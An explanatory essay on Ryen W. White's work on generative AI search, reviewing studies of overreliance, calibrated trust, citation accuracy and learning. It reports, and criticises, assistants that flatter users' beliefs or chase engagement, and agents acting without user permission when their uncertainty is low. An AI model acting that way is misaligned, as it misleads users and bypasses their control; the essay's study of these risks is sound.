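# Ryen W. White on overreliance, reliability and user trust in generative AI search

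## Ryen White, generative search and the question of trust

Ryen W. White is a computer scientist who studies how people look for information and how search engines could serve them better. His field, information retrieval, covers both the systems that find and rank documents and the behaviour of the people who use them, and much of his own work is about the people. In 2023 and 2024 he turned to generative search, in which a language model writes an answer from retrieved web pages, either replacing the usual list of links or appearing beside it. In *Navigating Complex Search Tasks with AI Copilots* (2023), White argued that AI assistants would let people bring harder tasks to search engines. He also warned that the assistants' answers can be wrong, that people rely heavily on them anyway, and that searchers may learn less and have less control. ("Copilot" is Microsoft's word for such an assistant.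 From 2024 White mostly wrote "agent".) These benefits and risks raise the practical question of how far people should trust an answer assembled for them from pages they have not read.

White wrote these texts at Microsoft Research. According to his Microsoft profile, *Ryen W. White*, he was until recently deputy director of the research lab in Redmond and is now a vice president leading applied science for OneDrive and SharePoint, the company's file storage and sharing products. He also edits the journal ACM Transactions on the Web and is an affiliate professor at the University of Washington, where his frequent co-author Chirag Shah works.

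Microsoft sells the products White writes about. His article explains generative search mainly through Bing Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's search engine, and devotes a figure to Microsoft's own software stack. It includes the assurance that the company's commitment to responsible AI "ensures that copilots are safe, secure, and transparent". For the estimate that half of all web searches go unanswered, an important part of the case for new tools, White cites the February 2023 blog post in which Microsoft announced its AI-powered Bing. His current team's page, Microsoft's *ODSP Applied Science*, lists next-generation retrieval for language models among its topics and ties the work to the company's Copilot strategy. White gains little by listing the faults of his employer's product, so his warnings deserve some extra credit, while his claims of benefit deserve closer scrutiny.

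### Misplaced belief before chatbots

By 2023 White had spent fifteen years studying the wrong conclusions people draw from search results. In *Cyberchondria* (2008), White and Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft colleague with medical training, used that word for unfounded, growing worry about common symptoms after reading search results and web pages.

For three common symptoms, they first counted how often pages linked each one to harmless causes and how often to serious ones. They compared a random crawl of 40 million web pages, the top results of Microsoft's general search engine and the results of a specialist health site. Among the causes they tracked for headache, brain tumour had a 3% share in the crawl, 26% in the general search results and 0% on the health site. The chance of developing a brain tumour in a given year was about 1 in 10,000. For muscle twitches, the share for ALS, a fatal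 nerve disease, was 7% in the crawl and 50% in the general search results.

Some people assumed that the most prominent search results described the most probable illnesses, which would have badly misled them. White and Horvitz surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who had searched for health information. About a quarter had typed in symptoms and expected web search to list possible diseases in order of likelihood. Nearly nine in ten recalled at least one search on basic symptoms that led them to material on serious illness. The respondents were volunteers, about a tenth of those invited. White and Horvitz also analysed search logs, but acknowledged that they could not tell from these whether people were afraid or curious.

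They also suggested how the skew might reinforce itself. Ranking systems treat clicks as a sign of relevance, so when worried people click on frightening results, those results rise to the top, where the next worried person finds them.

In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), White compared how searchers and search engines answered yes-no health questions with physicians' consensus answers. Searchers favoured "yes" more than the physicians' answers warranted, and the engine's results also favoured "yes", regardless of the correct answer. About half of the answers searchers settled on were wrong. A later study, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, found that searching shifted people's prior beliefs only slightly, although the order of results could change some of them.

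The figure of one half is a reason to doubt that the old list of links is the safe alternative, since those searchers could open the sources themselves and still went wrong about half the time. But it comes from one kind of health question on an engine more than a decade old, so it is not a baseline for search in general.

### How a generative search engine answers

White describes the process as it worked in Bing in 2023, with OpenAI's model GPT-4 doing the writing.

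1. The searcher types a request in ordinary language. The system adds context, such as the earlier turns of the conversation.
2. The request and the context go to an orchestrator, a program that passes information between the parts of the system.
3. The orchestrator calls on the language model, which writes search queries of its own. These are internal queries, and the model can produce them in several rounds.
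4. The search engine runs the queries, and the results become part of the material the model works from.
5. The model writes an answer, with links to web sources. The orchestrator can also slot in ready-made content from the search engine, such as a weather forecast or a share price.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents, then gives them to the model as material for its answer. White gives three reasons for using it: the company doesn't have to retrain a large model every time the world changes, the search results supply fresh and relevant information, and they let readers trace the answer to online sources. RAG is one way of grounding an answer, which means tying it to identifiable source material. Attribution means showing the reader which source a particular statement came from, usually with a link. An answer can be well grounded but poorly attributed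 if the model used good pages and the reader can't tell which page supports which statement. It can also include a link to a page that doesn't support the sentence beside it.

The model may search for the wrong thing, the search engine may return poor pages, or the model may misreport good ones. The 2008 study is relevant to the second problem. If a search for "headache" returns too many pages about brain tumours, the model starts with the same skewed sample that misled human readers. It might correct the skew because it was also trained on a lot of other medical text, but retrieval alone will not correct it.

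Generative search has become common. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, a 2025 news article in Communications of the ACM, reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had over two billion monthly users. White told the magazine that RAG had been a prominent theme at that year's main information retrieval conference.

### Planning a trip to Paris

To show what changes for the searcher, White uses a diagram from an earlier paper, *Taking Search to Task* (Shah, White and colleagues, 2023), which represents a search task as a tree. At the top is the overall goal, or macrotask. Below it are subtasks, which may split into smaller subtasks, and at the bottom are single actions such as queries and clicks. A helpful system would move down the tree by breaking a goal into parts, up by recognising the larger goal from the small actions, and across by predicting what comes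 next.

White uses a holiday in Paris as an example. The trip is the macrotask. Its subtasks might be finding a flight, choosing a hotel and deciding what to see, and each takes a series of queries and clicks. A traditional search engine receives only these queries and clicks, such as "hotels near the Louvre" and a click on the fourth result, and has to infer from them that the user is planning a holiday.

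With a list of links, the traveller does most of the work herself. She splits the trip into questions, turns each into a search query, scans the results, opens some pages, notices that two of them disagree about opening days, and pieces together a plan. With a copilot she can describe the whole trip at once: four days in May, two adults, a child who hates museums. As White puts it, searchers no longer need to break the goal into sub-queries, examine results and landing pages, or combine what they find. The copilot does this for them, but the traveller still has to say what she wants at the start and decide at the end whether to believe the answer.

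That last job has become harder. Reading several pages was laborious, but it would have shown her that the opening days were in doubt. A finished itinerary may give one answer without showing that the pages disagreed, and that answer may be wrong.

White comes close to this point in a table that sorts tasks by how demanding they are for people and for copilots. He lists creating content as easy for copilots but hard for people, and verifying as the reverse. He calls the examples anecdotal, and they reflect the systems of 2023. Even so, the table suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the copilot drafts and the person checks. But checking is easy only for someone who has the sources open or already knows the subject, and a traveller who has let the copilot do the reading may have neither advantage.

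White describes copilots as a complement to search engines, most useful when a task is complex or the searcher is struggling. Running a large model is expensive, and a traditional engine is good enough when people know exactly what they want, such as a hotel's address.

### Overreliance and calibrated trust

The usual terms for what can go wrong, overreliance and underreliance, come from research on automation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace them to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who treated "misuse" and "disuse" of machines as opposite failures. Overreliance is the modern word for misuse, and in generative search it means accepting a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues define it more broadly, to include giving a system a task it should not have. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct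 output, perhaps because the system made a mistake earlier.

Reliance and overreliance describe what people do, while trust is a state of mind. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that people can have trust without reliance, or reliance without trust. A tired traveller may doubt an itinerary but book it anyway to save an evening's work. Someone else may think highly of the system and still check every price because the tickets are expensive. Asking people how much they trust an answer therefore doesn't measure whether they rely on it.

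Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. Suppose a hypothetical generative search engine answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Seventy of the questions are easy, such as those about opening hours, and it gets 68 of them right. The other 30 are hard, such as whether two medicines are safe together, and it gets only 12 right. Three people use it. The first accepts every answer. The second distrusts AI in general and rejects half the answers at random. The third accepts the easy answers and checks all the hard ones against good sources, which we assume always give the right answer.

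| Searcher | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (underreliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects half at random | 10 | 40 |
| Accepts easy answers, checks hard ones | 2 | 0 |

The second searcher has halved his overreliance but also rejected 40 good answers. He trusts the engine less than the first searcher does, but his trust is no better calibrated, since he is as likely to reject the opening hours as the medical advice. The third searcher still accepts two wrong answers. She could avoid them only by checking everything, and then the engine would save her very little time. She needed to know where the errors cluster, and knowing that the engine is "80% accurate" would not have helped her much with that.

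Real answers are messier than this. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so it may not be possible to count answers as simply right or wrong. For example, an itinerary with one closed museum is not entirely wrong, but the traveller who follows it still won't be able to visit that museum.

White writes that searchers "rely a lot" on copilots' answers, which can be erroneous, but his article doesn't use the terms "overreliance" or "calibrated trust". He writes about trust mostly as something to build, for instance by giving sources or by displaying the model's internal queries in the conversation. Building trust is a different aim from calibrating it, because a feature that makes every answer more believable helps with the 80 that are right but does harm with the 20 that are wrong. Near the end, White adds that searchers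 should be able to verify answers with minimal effort, which is much closer to what the third searcher needs.

### The texts and their dates

Several of White's texts are stages of one argument. The keynote became an article, which he then revised and published in a magazine.

- **July 2023:** The keynote at the SIGIR conference in Taipei, the main annual meeting in information retrieval, which appears in the proceedings as White (2023), in *Tasks, Copilots, and the Future of Search*.
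- **September 2023:** A workshop on search tasks and generative AI, which Shah and White (2023), in *Report on the 1st Workshop on Task Focused IR*, wrote up that December.
- **November 2023:** The preprint of the article that grew out of the keynote.
- **April 2024:** The revised article, now with "agents" where the first version had "copilots".
- **May 2024:** A paper with Shah on using search and chat together.
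- **September 2024:** The revised article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists at large.
- **December 2024:** A paper with Shah on what AI agents need besides technical ability, and an edited book on generative AI and access to information.
- **June 2025:** An article with Suman Nath and others in the magazine Computer, on the move from search engines to "action engines" that carry out tasks for the user.
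- **Later in 2025:** The interview in Communications of the ACM, where White said that human use of search engines "may have reached its peak" as AI agents do more of the searching.

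## The warnings of 2023: wrong answers, reinforced beliefs and lost learning

In a section called "Challenges", White lists four problems with putting AI assistants into search engines: hallucination, bias, the effect on human learning and the loss of human control. The first three concern how answers affect the people who read them. He adds that ingrained search habits may keep people from adopting the new tools "despite the clear benefits to searchers". So White worries both that people are too slow to start using the tools and that they rely on the answers too much. The same person may do both, first resisting a tool and then believing every answer it gives.

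### Relying on wrong answers

White says gaps in the training data are a main cause of copilots' false or nonsensical answers. He presents RAG and other outside sources, such as Wikipedia, as a partial remedy. He also says people "rely a lot" on the answers, but he doesn't explain why, and he gives no figure and cites no study to support the claim.

Four of White's colleagues at Microsoft Research had already measured it. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues posted *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) four months before his article, and published the final version as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). They asked 90 online workers to imagine running a delivery business and to choose five times between two cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length when the rear seats were folded. Some participants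 had a search engine that returned links, and the others had a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that wrote a direct answer.

The first four choices were easy for the model. The researchers picked the fifth because the model tended to get it wrong. It often gave the roomiest car's cargo space with the seats up, which made that car look like the smallest.

| | Search links | Language model |
|---|---|---|
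| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the hard choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The 47% accuracy figure overstates how careful people were. Of the 51 people using the language model, 27 received a wrong answer on the hard choice, and all 27 picked the wrong car. The other 24 chose correctly because the model gave them correct information, often after they rephrased the question instead of pasting in the instructions. Nobody who saw a wrong answer asked again, although the cargo figure was implausibly small for such a big car. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

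Whether the faster tool is worth having depends on how often hard cases come up. If we take the table at face value, people using the language model would make more mistakes overall once about one in sixteen choices was hard. The true threshold may be lower, because the model's small lead on the easy choices could be due to chance.

The experiment is good evidence that people accept wrong answers when nothing prompts them to doubt, but it did not test generative search as Bing offered it. GPT-3.5 answered from its training, without retrieving pages, and gave no links to check. The workers earned a flat fee, so a wrong choice did not reduce their pay. The hard choice also came last, after four in which the tool had usually helped them.

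Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a simple warning in a second experiment, in which all 120 people used a language model. Some saw figures in red when the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and others also saw the more probable figures in green. On the hard choice, 26% of people who saw no colours picked the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

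The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours followed up on the hard choice, compared with only 2 of 19 without them. On an easy choice, 5 of 24 people with colours followed up. Most of the extra checking therefore happened where the errors were, as calibrated trust requires. Yet people's ratings of the tool's reliability barely differed between the groups, another sign that stated trust is a poor guide to how much people rely on a tool.

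The experiment's design favoured the warning, however. The researchers supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the hard task, so a second query was enough to correct the error. If a model assigned high confidence to a wrong answer, the mistake would appear in green. Even with the colours, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car.

### Checking, when people can check

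Newer systems search the web and link to their sources, and users can also check an answer in another tab. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether that is enough to keep people from accepting wrong answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot with web search and source links. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants also had a button that opened Google results, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

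Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a page outside any AI tool for every question, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to who checked, but people who trusted chatbots more checked less. The experiment probably encouraged checking, since participants knew that the extension was recording the pages they opened and had to report the chatbot's answer after every question.

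People who checked the chatbot's answers by opening more web pages were no more accurate, although those who consulted another AI tool were. This wasn't a fair test of web search, because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Someone who doubted the chatbot and turned to Google could easily find the same mistake.

The participants also made the opposite error, underreliance, which White's article does not discuss. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, even when the answer was correct.

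Several comparisons reviewed by Yazan and colleagues are more favorable to the new tools. Liang and colleagues (2025) had people use both Bing Chat and ordinary Bing search across 24 tasks. People performed equally well with both, but put in less effort and were more satisfied with the chat. White was describing Bing Chat, so this result supports his claim of benefits, at least on effort. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing products with ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google and chose just as well.

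Averages like these can hide overreliance, because good results on the many correct answers offset bad ones on the few that are wrong. Si and colleagues (2024), also in that review, found that people checking claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people reading Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but their accuracy fell when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. In a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), web search access made people less likely to agree blindly with an AI system, but they still did worse than people who had no AI.

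### Why the answers are convincing

The rhetoric scholars Orchard and Lodoen (2026) argue in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* that fluent wording makes people trust an answer, a claim White doesn't make. They say that a chatbot's prose sounds like a human expert's. The text arrives at once, already selected and summarised, with no visible author, and they argue that readers treat it as they would an expert's advice. They analyse how chatbots present information but do not measure its effect on readers.

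Some experiments are consistent with these warnings. According to Yazan and colleagues, Anderl and colleagues (2024) found that people judged information more credible when it was presented as a conversation than as static text, and were worse at spotting its inaccuracies. Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025) found that people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Some explained that the answers "sounded reasonable". That is a weak test of a language model's output, because its errors tend to sound reasonable too.

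### How often the answers are wrong

In these experiments, researchers measured how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often they encounter one in ordinary use. They either set the error rate themselves, as Yazan and colleagues did at three questions in six, or chose a task because the model failed at it.

Yazan and colleagues cite 2025 evidence from the company NewsGuard that chatbots still gave incorrect answers after searching the web. Their own experience preparing their study suggests that the problem is shrinking. They had planned to take all their questions from Search Arena, a public site for comparing AI search tools, using cases in which users had marked both answers as bad. By the time they ran the study, newer models answered most of those questions correctly, so the researchers kept one and wrote five harder ones, for which sources conflict or only partly match the question.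 White considered missing knowledge a main cause of error, but the models in this study failed even with plenty of relevant pages available, and RAG can't fix that just by retrieving more pages.

As errors become rarer, people have less reason to keep checking, so a searcher who has seen fifty good answers in a row is poorly prepared for a wrong one.

### The workshop's cautions

In September 2023, White and Chirag Shah held a two-day workshop on Microsoft's campus in Redmond. Nearly 50 people came, according to Shah and White. Two thirds of them were students, a fifth were faculty and the rest worked in industry. One question for the discussion groups was where *not* to use generative AI in search.

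Participants named health, safety and legal matters, where a wrong or incomplete answer could do serious harm. They also worried that users who know little about the subject may be unable to judge what they read. They noted that a task can look harmless in one situation and be risky in another. Shah and White report these as themes from the discussion. They don't say how many people held each view, and the views are not necessarily White's own.

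Yazan and colleagues found that when the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot, while people who knew more about chatbots tended to answer those questions more accurately. The workshop's participants worried about users who know little, and they may still be right about real expertise, because feeling familiar with a topic is not the same as knowing it. But a warning aimed at beginners would miss people who wrongly think they know the subject.

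### Answers that agree with the searcher

White warns that stereotypes in a model's training data affect its answers, and that combining several sources can amplify those stereotypes. A system trained on AI-written text can also pass its biases on to later versions. He adds that copilots may strengthen confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour what they already believe, by prioritising answers that fit the searcher's views. They may also give answers that keep her engaged "regardless of the ramifications".

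He doesn't explain how a search assistant would come to do this, but his proposals suggest a way. Elsewhere in the article, White recommends that copilots learn from users' likes, dislikes and expressions of gratitude, and he lists engagement as a possible measure of their performance. If people are more grateful for agreement than for correction, a system that learns from gratitude will learn to agree with them. White and Horvitz described a similar loop in 2008, in which worried people's clicks pushed frightening health pages up the rankings.

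Participants at the workshop also raised the possibility that a system that learns from biased users could create echo chambers. To test this properly, researchers would need to give a search assistant the same question from people with opposite opinions and compare the answers. None of the experiments above did this, so the evidence for White's warning is indirect.

The nearest test, by Yazan and colleagues, varied a chatbot's tone. Half of the participants used a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed by offering to explore the topic further. It gave the same facts as the neutral version. When the answer was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with it, though the data also fit an effect close to zero or one nearly twice as large. So a style meant to please can probably make an error more persuasive, even if the content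 doesn't flatter anyone's opinions.

People can also reinforce their beliefs without help from the system. Yazan and colleagues cite Elsweiler and colleagues (2025) for the finding that searchers fail to fact-check results that confirm what they already think. Even if a neutral assistant made mistakes at random, the errors people missed would therefore tend to support their existing beliefs. White's earlier work on health questions showed a similar weakness in ordinary search.

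### What people learn from a ready-made answer

White's third warning is that people may learn less when AI search spares them the effort of finding and reading pages. That effort takes time, but it exposes people to material they would otherwise miss, and a finished answer removes much of that exposure. In the abstract of his July 2023 keynote, on SIGIR's *Keynotes* (2023) page, White wrote that a single synthesised answer may reduce "opportunities for user learning and serendipity" (finding something useful by luck while looking for something else). The article makes a more guarded prediction of "fewer, new, or simply different learning opportunities". Almost any result would fit that prediction, so the keynote's version is the one worth testing.

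The largest test supports White. In online and laboratory studies with 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun (2025) compared people who learned about a topic from a language model's summaries with people who used web search. *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) reports that the summaries left people with shallower knowledge.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen expected to find the same but didn't. They assigned 194 people a debated topic, such as whether to ban bottled water or require school uniforms, and either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Before and after using the tool, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored the final explanation from 0 to 4 for coherence and for how many perspectives it covered. They had preregistered predictions that chatbot users would add fewer arguments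 and reason less critically, but neither difference was significant. Chatbot users also spent longer with their tool than search engine users did, which fits badly with the idea that a ready-made answer reduces effort.

This doesn't overturn the larger result, since a study of 194 people can miss a modest difference. The topics were old debates on which most people already have opinions, so they may not have had much to learn from either tool. The researchers also had to change their measure of new arguments after seeing the data, because most people hadn't repeated their earlier ones. Still, the study suggests that the loss White feared isn't automatic, and may depend on how much people already know and how they use the tool.

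Other studies suggest that traditional web search isn't the best standard for learning. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared chatbots, web search and books, and found that chatbot users' understanding was as accurate and complete as that of the other groups. The book readers scored poorly at first but may have remembered more later than the other two groups. This fits White's view that people learn through effort, but here web search belongs with the chatbot among the easier methods. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a shorter experiment in which people researching with ChatGPT reported less mental strain than people using a search engine. The search engine users seemed to engage with the subject in more depth.

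Research in education is more favourable to language models. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025, which generally linked use of the models to moderate or large gains in achievement. A later review of randomised trials, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, put the average gain in knowledge from personalised learning aids at about half a standard deviation, across 12 studies with 955 students. The reviewers had very low certainty in that figure, and the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find harm. Learning aids are also meant to increase what a student knows, while a search assistant can succeed by giving an answer that the searcher uses and forgets.

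Tests of what people remember about a topic may miss another loss, in their ability to judge sources. Orchard and Lodoen argue that people learn to tell which sources are relevant and credible by sifting through them. If they are right, someone who stops doing this could lose some of the skill she needs to notice a wrong answer, so the loss of learning that worries White could also increase the overreliance that worries him. This effect would take years to show up, and *The calculator analogy* points out that researchers don't yet have long-term studies of people who use language models.

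## The proposed remedies: sources, checkable answers and human control

White's article gives more space to remedies than to warnings. He calls the remedies "opportunities", describes most in a few sentences and tests none.

### What the assistant should show

White wants answers to link to the particular pages they draw on, not just to a website. Readers can then check a museum's opening hours in seconds instead of having to search for them from its home page. He also wants the assistant to display the queries it sends to the search engine, as Bing Chat did. If the traveller to Paris asked about May and the query mentions August, she can spot the mistake before she reads the answer.

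White also proposes that assistants show "faithful" reasoning, meaning the steps that actually led to the answer. Otherwise, plausible steps could make a wrong answer more convincing. He doesn't explain how a searcher would tell whether the reasoning is faithful.

In *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents*, White (2024) writes that people should be able to check citations "in a lightweight way, ideally without leaving the user experience". When he revised the article, he pointed to Google's Gemini as an assistant that already let people dig deeper and verify answers.

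To protect learning, White proposes assistants that recognise when someone is trying to learn and then offer detailed explanations, instructional videos, the sources themselves and help with setting goals. The magazine version of *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* gives Microsoft's partnership with Khan Academy, an education non-profit, as a good example. Recognising these tasks may be the hard part. "How does a mortgage work?" could come from a student or from a buyer who needs one figure quickly. An assistant that guesses wrong will annoy the buyer or give the student a shortcut, but it could ask the user instead of guessing.

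### Control of the question and control of the evidence

White says searchers leave the writing of the answer entirely to the model. They also lose some control over how the search is run, because the model writes the queries. In return, they can describe the task more fully, in ordinary language and over several turns.

White argues that more automation need not mean less control. "In reality, it is not a zero sum game", he writes, citing the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* argues that a design can have a high degree of both. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure still lets the photographer choose the subject and the moment. A traveller who describes her whole trip and corrects the system's draft may have more control over the result than one who types twenty queries.

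This argument is persuasive about the aims of a task but less so about the evidence. White says searchers want to know what information the system includes, what it leaves out and why. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people. When ChatGPT searched the web, it retrieved about 43 web addresses per request on average, but its answers cited only about four. The sources also varied by company. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

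The traveller can't object to a selection she never sees. The assistant could list all 43 addresses, but by reading them she would be doing the work she had handed over. So there is some trade-off between automation and control over the evidence.

White's general rule is that agents should collaborate by default and "must only take control with the permission of stakeholders". He also wants agents to consult people when values conflict, and to let searchers adjust how specific or varied the answers are. He calls for user studies of what happens when people have less control over the answer and more over the task.

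### Is checking easy for people and hard for machines?

White concludes that searchers should be able to trust agents and also verify their answers "with minimal effort". In his table of task difficulty, he rates verifying as easy for people and hard for machines, which makes this sound feasible. He kept the same ratings in all three versions of the article, but by 2026 both need qualification.

A person can easily check a statement if the link beside it leads to a page that supports it. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that 40–68% of citations from three generative search engines supported the statements they accompanied. The best "deep research" agent, a system that searches repeatedly and writes a long report, reached 79%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two other tests of such agents. In one, accuracy ranged from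 78% to 94%, while in the other the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring differed, so these figures don't show whether citations are improving. The same paper reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated, though Amani and colleagues found only 1–2% on the platforms they studied.

Amani and colleagues also split answers into single claims and looked for support for each one. The link directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, depending on the platform. A different link in the same answer supported some of the other claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only from pages that the system had retrieved but never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any page the researchers could examine. When only an uncited page supports a claim, readers have to find a source themselves, even though the system already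 had one.

Language models can often tell whether a page supports a claim, but they are less dependable at judging whether the claim is true. Amani and colleagues used language models, several of them small and fairly old, to check whether pages supported claims, and the models agreed with human judges 93% of the time. When the models rated the quality of whole answers on a five-point scale, including their factual accuracy, they came within one point of people's ratings only 67–77% of the time.

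People struggle with that too, even when they can search the web. When Yazan and colleagues split the questions by whether the chatbot was right, they detected a benefit from consulting a second AI tool only where the chatbot was right. The second tool seems to have reassured people who already had a correct answer without reliably helping those who had a wrong one.

In the 2024 revision, White also suggests that several agents could critique and refine each other's output to make answers more accurate. This would require machines to be good at the task his table still lists as hard for them.

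### How often people open the sources

Most people don't use the source links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview, so they will have missed some clicks.

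Many searches don't deserve a check, so people who skip one aren't necessarily careless. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) set a stricter test by asking 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They didn't mention the references to the students. Seven of the systems showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference, which is close to what White had asked for, but students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students hovered more than they clicked, so making a check easier probably does help, but 12 students are too few to measure by how much.

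People who do check may ignore the chatbot's links. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited came from those links. Making sources more prominent may not change how people use them. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people who expanded the sources beside an AI answer went on to read more often, but all four groups, each shown a different source display, cited about five and a half sources per essay.

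### Why a cheap check can still fail

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would cause, outweighs the effort of checking. The following example is not White's, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose one in ten of the assistant's answers about opening days is wrong, and each wrong answer wastes two hours of the traveller's time. Without checking, she loses an average of 12 minutes per answer. If a check takes three minutes and always reveals the error in time, she should check every answer. But if she believes that only one answer in a hundred is wrong, she expects a three-minute check to save only 1.2 minutes on average, so she skips it. She then loses an average of nine minutes more per answer than if she had checked.

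If a designer puts the source in a pop-up and halves the time a check takes, to 90 seconds, the traveller still skips it because she thinks a check is worth only 72 seconds. Her losses therefore stay the same. White's remedy would work if the designer got the check below 72 seconds. But if the traveller believed that only one answer in a thousand was wrong, a check would have to take about seven seconds, which is enough to glance at a preview but not to read a page.

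Links can make this problem worse by making an answer look more reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population, found that incorrect and made-up links also raised trust. So a link makes an answer easier to check but also makes checking seem less necessary. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts.

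A more promising approach is to warn people where errors are more likely. Amani and colleagues found that claims without any support scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for ChatGPT claims that the adjacent link supported. A system could run the same kind of check on its own answers and mark the unsupported sentences. Like the coloured figures that Spatharioti and colleagues tested, these marks would lead readers to expect more errors in particular places. They would still miss errors copied from an inaccurate page.

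### Permission, and acting without it

White's warnings barely change between the three versions of his article, but his wording on human control does.

| | November 2023 | April 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's role when several agents work together | "staying informed and in control throughout" | "in the loop throughout" | "in the loop throughout" |
| Agents taking control | Only with permission | Only with permission | Only with permission |
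| Agents acting unprompted | Updates and suggestions, with permission | They "could" also act directly when their uncertainty is low | They "can" also act directly when their uncertainty is low |
| Trust | Searchers should trust copilots "in general" but verify answers | Searchers should trust agents but verify answers | Searchers should trust agents but verify answers |

White's later phrase, "in control", suggests that people can change course, whereas being "in the loop" can mean only that they approve a result. This difference shouldn't be given too much weight, because the 2023 wording described AutoGen, an existing framework for combining agents, while the later phrase comes from a new passage about what such systems might do in search.

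The clause about low uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the permission rule. In White's sentence, "with permission" comes before the part about acting directly, and it isn't clear that it also applies to that part. If low uncertainty is a substitute for permission, the clause contradicts the rule. The two would be consistent if the searcher gave permission in advance, for example to book any restaurant table that she can cancel for free, and the agent acted within those limits whenever it was sure enough, but White doesn't say this.

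Low uncertainty alone is a poor reason for an agent to act without asking the user, because the consequences of a mistake also matter. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of booking the wrong hotel. If the traveller can cancel for free, the mistake hardly matters. If the room costs €1,000 and she can't get a refund, the average loss is €20, and a ten-second question would be well worth asking. The agent may also misjudge its own uncertainty. For example, it may be certain about the price but mistaken about what she wants.

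### Harms that better answers would not fix

White also wants links for an economic reason. If fewer people visit websites, their owners have less reason to write new material, and later models will have less to learn from. He calls this the "paradox of reuse" and sees attribution as vital to preventing it.

Click data from Chapekis and colleagues cast doubt on this plan. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for query wording and differences between people, although the data can't prove that the overviews caused it. White's other proposals could widen the gap. If searchers can check a citation without leaving the page, the publisher gets credit but no visit, a conflict White doesn't discuss.

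A book that White co-edited contains some of the strongest criticism. In *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) argue that the job of judging sources passes to the model, and that readers are unlikely to click through diligently to check its work. They also expect assistants to send less traffic to websites, even when crediting them, because assistants make the references less prominent. Bhaskar Mitra is a close colleague of White's who works at Microsoft Research and co-wrote the paper that introduced the task tree.

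Mitra and colleagues raise problems that citations would not solve. Search engines learn from clicks, so if people stop clicking, the results may get worse, including those the assistant reads. Like Orchard and Lodoen, they worry that people will lose the skill of judging sources. And only a few companies have the data and computing power to build these systems, which lets them decide what values the answers reflect. Mitra and colleagues call their account incomplete and speculative, and the evidence above directly supports only their prediction about clicks.

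They also report an objection by White's co-author Shah and the linguist Emily Bender, who argue that treating language models as search engines may be a category error. A language model learns to produce plausible text, which is different from finding documents.

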